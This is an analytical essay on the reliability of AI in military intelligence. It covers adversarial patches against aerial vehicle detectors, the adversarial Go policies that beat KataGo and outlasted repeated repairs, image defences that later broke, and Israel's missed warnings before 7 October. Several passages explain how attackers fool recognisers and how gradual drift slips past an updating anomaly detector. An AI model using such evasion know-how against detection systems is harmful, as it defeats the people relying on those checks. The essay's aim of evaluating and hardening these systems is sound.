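CSIS concludes that the Maven platform can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence is an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. This is a large saving of labour, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The speed gains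 look solid, but the claim about rigour still needs published error rates to support it.

### How an adversarial input works

Besides natural conditions such as snow, a recogniser may face an opponent who is trying to defeat it. To create an adversarial input, an attacker searches for changes to the image that make the model's score wrong, without changing the model's weights.

A simplified model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values,

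s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a tiny amount ε. If he changes every pixel in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out. If all n weights are the same size w, the deliberate change lowers the score by nεw, whereas random noise typically shifts it by only √n·εw. In an image of a million pixels, the deliberate change shifts the score 1,000 times as far. Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. A model can therefore pass every test with ordinary noise and still fail on a deliberately altered image that looks unchanged to a person.

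Few attackers can alter the pixels inside someone else's camera, so a practical attack usually needs a pattern on a physical object. In the best-known example, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle in 2017 with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle, though anyone looking at it would see a turtle. The classifier evidently relied on visual details that mean nothing to people.

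### RAND's test with a Jeep and a drone

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, examined whether an enemy could hide something valuable from the United States with the kind of patterns that have fooled image recognition in laboratories. In the study's scenario, American forces search with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. AI systems analyze the data, and people review only what the systems detect. The researchers assumed that the enemy could not break into American networks, since an enemy who could would have more destructive options.

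They first tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Their classifier correctly identified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures. An attacker with a complete copy of the model cut this to 8 per cent, and one who had to build a substitute without the training data or the model's design cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, although the researchers warn that the simple pictures may have made it easy to build a good substitute.

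Next they drove a Jeep around a remote property with patterned sheets attached to it or lying along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They ran the video through three detectors, each trained on different overhead images, and designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detectors. When they had added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors the patterns sometimes worked at about 100 feet, where the detectors saw the Jeep as two objects, for example. Above that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and they stopped working. (One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without any pattern, which is the kind of accidental failure that Simpson described.)

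Zhang and colleagues conclude that patterns pose less danger to military systems than academic papers imply. An enemy cannot choose the camera's height or angle. They estimate that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work from a realistic distance, which rules out moving vehicles. The estimate is rough because the effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and surveillance cameras have longer lenses than the drone in the test. An attacker still has to prepare for many views, because the defender needs only one good one.

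Another of their arguments is weaker. They calculate that even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. As they acknowledge, this assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the detector may miss the vehicle for many frames in a row. A tracking program that reacted to one detection in a hundred frames would also react to many false alarms.

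In the radar test, the researchers added a simulated metal reflector, which shows up as a bright spot, to each vehicle in a set of radar images. The detector's score for locating and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56. An enemy would also gain little from hiding a vehicle this way, because the bright spot would attract attention.

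In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a specially computed disturbance lowered accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, but adding ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. This supports the researchers' view that an enemy would often do better with old-fashioned methods than with sophisticated ones.

They also recommend combining sensors, because a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But a simple majority vote among the sensors may not be enough. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly.

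RAND's own scenario is one reason to take the threat more seriously than RAND does. If people see only the images the software flags, a pattern that fools only the software is enough to hide an object, because no person will look at the missed image. Zhang and colleagues expect developers to retrain quickly once they discover an attack, but admit that such attacks are hard to notice. Retraining against one pattern also leaves others untested, and Go-playing programs repaired this way later lost to new attacks.

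### Newer tests on aerial images

More recent work supports RAND's warning about the gap between digital and outdoor tests, but also gives more reason for concern about patterns on vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns against a detector trained on one of the data sets RAND had used. In digital images, strips around a car worked best and lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by up to 86 per cent on average. Outdoors, a sheet on the roof worked better because the camera could see it more consistently. It reduced the confidence score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level.

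The roof sheet measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, so a pattern that fits on a car can have a large effect when the camera sees it clearly. But Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and they used an old detector, YOLOv3.

A lower score hides the car only if it falls below the system's detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9, the roof sheet would reduce that to between 0.18 and 0.31. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car, while one with a threshold of 0.15 would still flag it but raise more false alarms elsewhere. Changing conditions are a problem for attackers too. Woo and Lee simulated weather while designing their patterns, expecting this to make them more reliable, but found that it did not necessarily help and could make them worse.

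### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

Zhang and colleagues did not test decoys, although armies have far more experience with them than with computed patterns. Decoys cause more false alarms, while camouflage causes more misses. If an army puts out two decoys for every real launcher, a recogniser that cannot tell them apart has a precision of at most one in three, however well it recognises launchers. The army does not need to know anything about the recogniser, and the same decoys may also fool people.

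Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers fooled human observers. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, after Russian drone operators saw them and passed on their positions. Ukraine benefits from a high count, but even a few such strikes would have justified the cost of the copies.

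Camouflage also seems to work against machines. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of its targets because they are camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets in the open. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a controlled test, and he gave no figure for how often human pilots find the same targets. His company still leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

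In September 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels air base. Some observers took the tyres for crude armour against drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that putting tyres on a plane's wings makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. It is therefore reasonable to think the tyres were meant to disguise the bombers from image-matching missiles, but the evidence is limited because she was describing a general weakness and not the result of an attack.

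On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck bombers at several Russian airfields, and video from the drones showed hits on aircraft with tyres on their wings. The tyres didn't save those planes, but human pilots were steering the drones and could see what they were aiming at. Neither side has published evidence that tyres have caused an automatically guided missile to miss.

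## What repeated repairs achieved in Go-playing programs

Intelligence services do not publish how well their repaired systems perform against opponents who have had time to adapt. The clearest measurements of what repairs achieve come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all of them. KataGo, a free program, plays Go far better than any human. Researchers can attack it, wait for its developers to repair it, and attack it again, and no one can dispute who won each game.

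### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It plays better when it searches more positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but had no access to the weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

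The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use KataGo got no points for that territory until it had captured the stray stones. In 247 of a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed before capturing them, each time estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. Like the Air Force's missile recogniser, KataGo was most misleading in conditions unlike its training.

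The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where passing is the right move because whoever plays the next stone loses stones. Another attacker learned to set up such positions, and it consistently beat the repaired KataGo but lost to the unrepaired one.

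Training the attacker further against the repaired program produced a much stronger attack. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. It won 97 per cent of its games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop.

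The attacker is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it, because anyone who sees the danger can capture the small inner group first. Humans can also copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied how it played and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three kinds of repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such loops. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

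In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They expected Go to be an easy case because KataGo plays far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which weakness to fix.

In one defence, KataGo's developers kept patching the program. After a year of patching, a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games with a new kind of loop. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo searching 512 positions by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training data, and the win rates fell to 3 per cent and zero respectively. The researchers then trained another loop attacker, which won 75 per cent.

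They also trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which supplied 18 per cent of its training games, and then trained the attacker against the retrained KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, but lost 59 per cent of games to the attacker produced in the ninth round. It was also worse at ordinary Go and lost 66 per cent of its games to the unrepaired program it started from.

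For the remaining defence, the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top humans, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained loop attacker.

The table shows how the new loop attackers did against each repair. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics chip of a standard type. Except in the first row, the last column counts only the training added to an earlier attacker.

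| Program and repair | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions | At 65,536 positions | Training for the new attacker (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, rule against early passing | 96% | – | 2,223 |
| KataGo May 2023, 5 months of loop positions | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| KataGo December 2023, 12 months | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| KataGo May 2024, latest attacks added | 75% | 56% | 293 |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% | 5,114 over nine rounds |
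| New program with a transformer | – | 78% | 409 |

Each win rate is a minimum because a better attacker may exist. The repairs clearly helped, since no later attacker did as well at 4,096 positions as the one in 2022. But the computation needed for a new attack on the official program did not rise with each repair, and the last attack needed the least, at 293 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues guess that the attack on the December 2023 version needed so much computation because its training schedule was slow, so the later drop probably doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

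*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and cut the success rate of the original loop attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The study left tests against new attacks for future work. According to KataGo's website, the official program began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. There seems to be no public test of these networks against newly trained attackers.

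### Learning examples without the concept

KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, offers a plausible explanation of the original weakness. He suggests that the network judges a group's strength by something like following its stones in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A large loop has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. If a loop has six liberties and the network counts them three times, it gets 18. The loop then looks safe against an enemy group with ten liberties, but the loop will actually be captured first.

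This shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural positions. A network that learned the correct rule would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, so training only weakly favours that rule. In *Go has been un-solved*, the developer said he was more than 70 per cent confident that the main cause was a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. The transformer's defeats are evidence against the role of convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

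Adding loop positions to the training data removes the errors on those positions. The network can do this either by learning what a loop is or by learning exceptions, such as "a loop of about this size around a group of about this shape is weak". Both reduce the training error equally, and the procedure favours the general rule only if the examples are varied enough to be hard to fit with exceptions.

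The later attacks suggest that KataGo learned something closer to a set of exceptions than to a general rule. Successive attackers changed the size and position of the loop and the shape of the group inside it. Humans see these as the same trick, and a player who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest, but KataGo repeatedly lost to the next version. Even attackers that began from an early stage, before the loop trick had appeared, often ended up using it. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer was still a loop attack, as was another that looked quite different on the board.

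KataGo had probably learned part of the concept of a loop rather than only memorising positions, but not enough to cover loops that an attacker had designed to be unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a loop on one of them. The difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer, and training on loop positions had changed the same parts. The second major patch also took effect faster than the first.

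An image recogniser could fail in the same way. Suppose it misses launchers under camouflage nets, and its developers add 500 pictures of launchers under green nets to its training data. It may learn that a green net with a certain texture means a launcher, and still miss a launcher under a white net.

### Defences that failed in image recognition

Image recognition has a longer record of defences that worked until somebody attacked them deliberately. Many defences stopped attackers from calculating which pixels to change, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding random noise before the image reached the model. The standard attacks then failed, but images that could fool the model still existed.

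In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences. They broke six completely and one partly, mostly by replacing the step that obstructed their search for an attack with a smooth approximation. The inventors had often tested their defences only against attacks that weren't designed to overcome them. Training on freshly generated adversarial inputs held up better, much as the arms race did in Go. Wang and colleagues describe this training as somewhat effective but resource-intensive.

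These attackers knew how the defences worked and could inspect the models. The Go attackers could not see KataGo's weights, but they could practise against the program itself.

### The case for patching

A patch is worthwhile if it makes attacks take more effort than an attacker can spare, even if it does not stop every possible attack. In the nine-round arms race, attackers that the researchers trained separately won 81 and 91 per cent of games against KataGo when it searched 512 positions, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it searched 4,096. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

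Repairs also took much less compute than attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the defence took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This advantage is smaller in practice because the researchers needed the attackers in order to know what to repair. A defender who wants to find weaknesses before the enemy does has to do both kinds of training.

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with real opponents is practice. The original loop attacker played about a million games, and KataGo never changed in response. If each attempt has a chance p of exposing a weakness, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is

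1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an opponent with 20 attempts has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a million attempts is practically certain to succeed. A patch that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work would cut the first opponent's chance to 0.2 per cent, but the second would still be practically certain to succeed.

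However, an attack developed on one system can work against another. The loop attacker trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. At that rate, 11 attempts give an even chance of at least one win. RAND's attack on an image classifier similarly carried over from a substitute model.

### Which conditions hold in intelligence work

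Opponents get much more practice in some intelligence tasks than in others. Smugglers can send many parcels through a screening system and see which ones arrive. An army hiding launchers can try different nets and decoys every week, but the results are harder to interpret, because a launcher that survives may have escaped detection or the enemy may have had better targets. A courier whose phone is under secret surveillance gets almost no feedback, because the service that flagged him has strong reasons not to reveal it. People planning a single large attack can't practise it, but they can observe how the other side reacts to smaller movements.

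Few opponents will have a copy of the model they face, but many will have access to commercial image-recognition models trained on similar pictures, and leaks such as the SKYNET slides can reveal what a system measures. Patching is therefore likely to work best against opponents who act rarely and learn little from each attempt, and worst against routine activities such as smuggling and camouflage.

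An intelligence service defending a recogniser is also in a mostly worse position than KataGo's developers. The developers knew the result of every game and received records of the attacks from the researchers, whereas an intelligence service cannot add a threat it never noticed to its training data. KataGo can generate as many new positions as its developers want, but pictures of a rare missile are hard to get. A recogniser can also raise false alarms, a problem that Go does not have. For example, a recogniser trained to flag anything under a net will also flag a good deal of farm machinery.

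The defender has some advantages that KataGo lacked. A service can retrain its model without telling anyone and check flags against other sensors. Tseng and colleagues suggest that defences which update during an attack might do better than a fixed program. A human reviewer could also catch some errors that only a machine would make, if the reviewer sees the right cases, just as a Go player could have saved KataGo's loops if told when to take over.

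### How to tell improvement from a list of exceptions

A falling error rate on known failures is weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule, since a list of exceptions would produce the same result. KataGo, for example, did very well against old attackers after each patch. A more informative test withholds a whole family of failures from training. Developers could train a launcher recogniser on green nets, tarpaulins and foliage, then test it on white nets. If performance on the withheld family improves with each repair, the model is learning something about hidden launchers in general.

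The people who look for new failures should be independent of those who made the repair, and they should have the same budget in each round. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. For a recogniser, the equivalent might be the hours a skilled team needs to find a disguise that works. If that rises from 10 hours to 200 over several repairs, the system is getting harder to fool, even if the team always succeeds.

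Two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many failures remain. If one finds n₁ kinds of failure, the other finds n₂, and m are common to both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure and the other finds 30. If 20 are common to both, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 50. If only two are common to both, the estimate is 600, and patching the 68 they have found would leave most kinds unfixed. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because failures that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

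The result also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. Separate attackers kept finding loops, but each found a different version. This suggests that KataGo has few weaknesses if all loops count as one, and a very large number if each version counts separately. A repair that enabled the program to recognize loops in general would remove nearly all of them at once. Developers should therefore group failures by probable cause before counting them, and check whether fixing a few failures in a group also fixes the rest.

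They also need to measure the false alarm rate and miss rate on ordinary cases after every repair. The version of KataGo that went through nine rounds had become harder to exploit but worse at Go, and testing it only against attackers would not have revealed the weaker play.

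## Israel's warning systems before the attack of 7 October 2023

Soon after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, commentators suggested that it had evaded Israel's automated surveillance by preparing so openly, and for so long, that the preparations looked ordinary. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, the Israeli military later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

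Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that failed to prevent the attack. The military and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published findings from their own inquiries in early 2025, and a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's inquiries that November. No state commission has yet investigated the political leadership. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November for a bill to create one, but the bill needs three more readings.

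### What Israel relied on

A barrier about 40 miles long ran along the Gaza border, above and below ground. It cost over a billion dollars and carried sensors, cameras and remotely operated machine guns, according to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a scholarly article on the causes of the surprise. Women soldiers known as observers watched the border from posts and control rooms. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* also lists drones, satellites, balloons and the monitoring of Gaza's communications. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the NSA, did much of that monitoring.

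It is far less clear how much of this material was analysed automatically. New Lines Magazine asserts that algorithms sorted the surveillance data before analysts saw it, and that these algorithms contained human biases, but it gives no example of a warning they missed. The best official evidence concerns speech-to-text software. Roni Numa, a retired general, heads the military's inquiry into its handling of Hamas's attack plan. In 2026 he said he was shocked to find people in the units who thought such software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and a reader who doesn't know the culture may miss what the words imply. But his reported remarks include no example of a warning missed this way.

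The published findings do not describe any program that classified activity in Gaza as normal or abnormal, so any claim that Hamas fooled one relies on a guess about what Israel was using.

### How ordinary behaviour can mislead a detector

RealClearWire's *Israel's Intel Fail* (2023), published five days after the attack, argued that Hamas had studied Israel's systems since the 2021 war and fed them "misleading business-as-usual information". According to the article, Hamas avoided going silent because an abrupt change would have raised an alarm. The article offers no evidence for these claims, but the method could work.

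Suppose an anomaly detector counts the people who approach the fence each day. If x is today's count, μ is the recent average and σ is the usual day-to-day variation, a simple detector flags the day when

|x − μ| / σ > 3.

An opponent can keep x normal and prepare in some way that the detector doesn't measure. He can also change what counts as normal. Most detectors keep updating the average, since otherwise every change of season would set them off. A common rule moves the average a fraction α of the way towards each new count:

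new μ = μ + α(x − μ).

If the opponent raises the count by g people a day, the average rises too and eventually lags the count by g/α. Suppose α is 0.1 and σ is 10, so the detector reacts to a gap of more than 30 people. An opponent who adds one person every two days keeps the count only about 5 above the average. After 100 days he is sending 50 more people to the fence than at the start, usually without setting off an alarm. The detector would have flagged the extra 50 if he had sent them all at once.

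People adjust in much the same way. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, Hamas fighters began openly and repeatedly approaching the fence in early 2023 so that the soldiers watching it would get used to their presence.

### What Hamas did to appear harmless

There is good evidence that Hamas deceived Israel. The Israeli military's summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), describes systematic deception that strengthened the belief that Hamas did not want a large war. Hamas leaders apparently staged conversations that they knew Israel would intercept. They reportedly used wired phones for the real planning and kept the timing from almost everyone until the final hours. Hamas also stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022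 and May 2023.

Hamas sent reassuring signals through channels that Israel monitored. Staged conversations are meant to mislead whoever interprets them, and the known conclusions came from human analysts and commanders, so the deception would have worked just as well on an intelligence service without machine learning.

Some of Hamas's behaviour also contradicts the theory that it avoided abrupt changes. Hamas revived violent protests at the fence in the month before the attack, then kept the border completely quiet for the last 24 hours. According to Zitun in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, the military found that intelligence officers had not flagged the quiet as suspicious. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* quotes a duty officer who had "nothing to write in my daily report". People welcomed the calm, and some commanders brought their children to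 the base for the holiday. The detector described above measures distance from the average in either direction, so it could have flagged an unusually quiet Friday as readily as an unusually violent one.

Hamas also did not have to fake much of its traffic, because Unit 8200 concentrated on senior leaders and had a policy of not tracking lower-ranking commanders. The unit had also stopped intercepting Hamas's hand-held radios. By the military's account, dozens of operatives knew of the plan at first, hundreds by the evening before the attack and thousands overnight. That surge should have been easy to see in communications data, but an anomaly detector could not have found it in traffic that the unit did not collect.

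### The plan and the people who recognised it

Israel's intelligence services obtained versions of Hamas's plan for the attack in 2018 and 2022, according to Shin Bet findings reported in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). The 2022 version, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and machine guns on the border fence, and gunmen crossing by motorcycle and paraglider, all of which Hamas used in the attack.

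Intelligence chiefs judged Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, to be beyond the group's abilities. Military planners assumed that Hamas could cross the border at no more than eight points, but it had more than 60 routes, according to Class FM's *Israel's army admits failures in staving off Oct. 7, 2023, Hamas attack*. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began, Ynetnews reports. Accounts differ on whether it reached Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, it did not, but Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovich (2026), in a Hebrew-language investigation for the news site Ynet, report that it did.

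In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. Her superiors reportedly called the scenario imaginary. She kept sending warnings until a few days before the attack. A message from this period, which *Bringing Politics Back In* attributes to a border observer, states that the plan "is no longer just on paper". It adds that Israel would probably not get enough notice to prevent an attack and should prepare to limit the damage.

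Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza, denies that he disregarded the warnings. In court filings described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), he argues that he had ordered the search for Hamas's exercises himself and had set up a discussion to challenge the prevailing view. But he did not invite the officer who had raised the alarm, and the discussion was scheduled for after the autumn holidays. The military holds him personally responsible, and the court rejected his petition against his dismissal. His defence may still be partly true, because he could have taken the warning seriously without treating it as urgent.

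Before the attack, observers on the border reported that drones were flying close to the fence every day and that Hamas was practising attacks on a replica of an Israeli observation post. On 19 September the division's intelligence staff circulated a report on Hamas units rehearsing raids and hostage-taking, but officials there remained convinced that a large ground attack was impossible.

### The night before the attack

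More signs arrived in the last day and a half. The table shows how officials interpreted them.

| Time | What Israel detected | How officials read it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | Gradual activation of 45 Israeli SIM cards in Gaza | A similar number a year earlier | Michigan Public |
| 6 October | No protests at the border | Welcome calm | Ynetnews |
| About 23:00 | A Hamas commander apparently preparing a raid | Routine training | *Bringing Politics Back In* |
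| 01:00 on 7 October | Emergency preparations by Hamas | No interest in escalation, given other signs of restraint | Michigan Public |
| 03:03 | Several Hamas brigades activating phone networks | Possible offensive activity; at worst a small raid | Michigan Public; *Bringing Politics Back In* |

Before the attack began at 6:29, Shin Bet sent a small team south, but Halevi and the regional commander decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the division over the holiday. The fighting killed 157 of those soldiers.

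The SIM cards, which would let Hamas's phones work on Israeli networks, are the best-known of these signs. Shin Bet's comparison with the previous year was weak evidence of safety. Even if half of all such activations came before an attack, a single earlier one would have passed harmlessly half the time. Halevi also disputed that the numbers were similar. He said that such activations had happened before, though not on the same scale, according to The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025). (Some earlier accounts put the number of phones in the hundreds.)

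The military's inquiry identified five warning signs from the night before the attack and found that officers had explained each of them away, mostly by pointing to similar incidents in the past. But signs that are each familiar can still be rare in combination. For example, if each sign appeared on one harmless night in ten, independently of the others, all five would appear together on one harmless night in 100,000.

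The five signs weren't independent, because a large exercise could produce all of them at once. If Hamas held four such exercises a year and invaded once in ten years, a night with all five signs would have about a 2 per cent chance of ending in an invasion. These figures are invented, but they show how officials could be right that an exercise was more likely and still be wrong to do so little, since a 2 per cent chance of invasion is reason enough to wake 671 soldiers.

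Officers also feared that visible preparations would reveal to Hamas what Israel could intercept. The inquiry concluded that they could have raised readiness without giving away their sources. It also found that no single authority had all the information, and that an alert would have been likely if one had. Software is good at combining scattered signals, so better automation might have helped. It would not necessarily have raised the alarm, because a model trained on past nights would have had many examples of exercises and none of an invasion.

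One technical failure did matter. At 23:00 a Unit 8200 system developed a serious fault, and its operators shut it down until 05:00. The unit's commander says he reported the fault, but the report did not reach the senior leaders, who had no corroborating information from the system and did not know it was off. Any warning display should distinguish a working system that detects nothing from one that is switched off, because only the first provides some evidence of calm.

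### Why officials dismissed the signs

The best-supported explanation is a fixed belief that Hamas was deterred and too weak for a large attack. The military's inquiry and the Turgeman committee both treat this belief as central. It explains why very different kinds of evidence were dismissed, from a captured plan to what observers saw through their cameras. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), blames conformity across most of the military intelligence directorate. The directorate had a unit to argue against the prevailing view, and the unit's head reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before the attack.

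*Bringing Politics Back In* argues that the belief also suited the government. Netanyahu's coalition wanted a quiet Gaza while it expanded settlements in the West Bank, so its leaders had little reason to question the intelligence services' confidence. When intelligence chiefs warned in the summer of 2023 that Israel's internal divisions might invite a war, Netanyahu discounted the warning. The services made the mistake themselves, and this argument explains why nobody above them corrected it.

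Israel probably lost its best chance of learning the date of the attack through the decline of its human sources. Shin Bet found that its spy network in Gaza was poor after Hamas uncovered one of its operations in 2018. Hamas briefed its men so late that even well-placed informants might have had only hours to report. But hundreds of people had been told by Friday evening, so one or two low-ranking informants could have made a difference. More sources would not have helped with the plan itself, which Israel already had but did not believe.

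Overreliance on technology explains the weak defence better than it explains the missed warning. When asked about a mass breach of the fence, a former commander of the southern front said there was "no such scenario in which thousands will rush into Israel". In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen fighters had got through an earlier version of the fence, and the military apparently never tested the new one. During the attack, cheap drones knocked out about 100 machine-gun posts and the towers that relayed the camera pictures. The control rooms lost the pictures because so much depended on a few exposed towers, a weakness that a realistic exercise could have revealed.

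Jacob Rimer, a former Israeli security official, blames the failure on human misuse of technology in Ynetnews' *October 7 failure*. He works as an AI consultant and may be inclined to defend the technology, but the official findings largely support him. Lappin's *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* quotes the Turgeman committee's conclusion that the information Israel held "could and should have led to an alert". Israel collected the signals, and some of its people understood them, but more senior people dismissed them. The attack is therefore much weaker evidence against machine learning than commentators often claim, and better evidence against cutting back on Arabic speakers, informants and soldiers because machines seem sufficient to guard the border.

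### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

According to some reports, Hamas first planned to attack on the eve of Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing changes in Israel's deployments. The military then treated the episode as a false alarm. Scholars of intelligence call this the warning paradox. A correct warning prompts a reaction that makes the enemy hold back, so the warning then looks wrong.

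This may not have happened at Passover. Ynetnews reports that Hamas postponed the attack to prepare its elite forces. An Israeli military official quoted by Class FM said Hamas had come close to attacking three times before but delayed for unknown reasons.

In late September 2023, some officers in the southern command thought a limited Hamas raid so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but the military sent more infantry to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. No attack came. *Bringing Politics Back In* reports that confidence in deterrence then grew. One officer said that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had seen the preparations and "decided to wait". Two weeks later, just before the attack of 7 October, the military did not send reinforcements.

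The paradox distorts the record even when everyone keeps it honestly. Let p be the share of warnings that concern a real planned attack, and d the share of those attacks that the reaction prevents. The precision that appears in the record is

recorded precision = p(1 − d).

If 4 in 10 warnings are correct and the reaction prevents three-quarters of the attacks, only one warning in ten will appear correct in the record, because prevented attacks look like false alarms. If the reaction prevents every attack, every warning will look like a false alarm. A commander who reads this record will learn to ignore the warnings. A model trained on data that label these cases "harmless" will learn the same, and further training on such labels will make it more confident.

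The SIM cards may be an example. Shin Bet was reassured because a similar number had come into use at the same time in 2022, but Ynetnews reports that Hamas had originally planned to invade during the Jewish holidays that autumn. If the earlier activations were preparations for that invasion, Shin Bet was reassured by signs of an attack that Hamas had postponed. This is speculation, since the published findings do not explain what happened in 2022.

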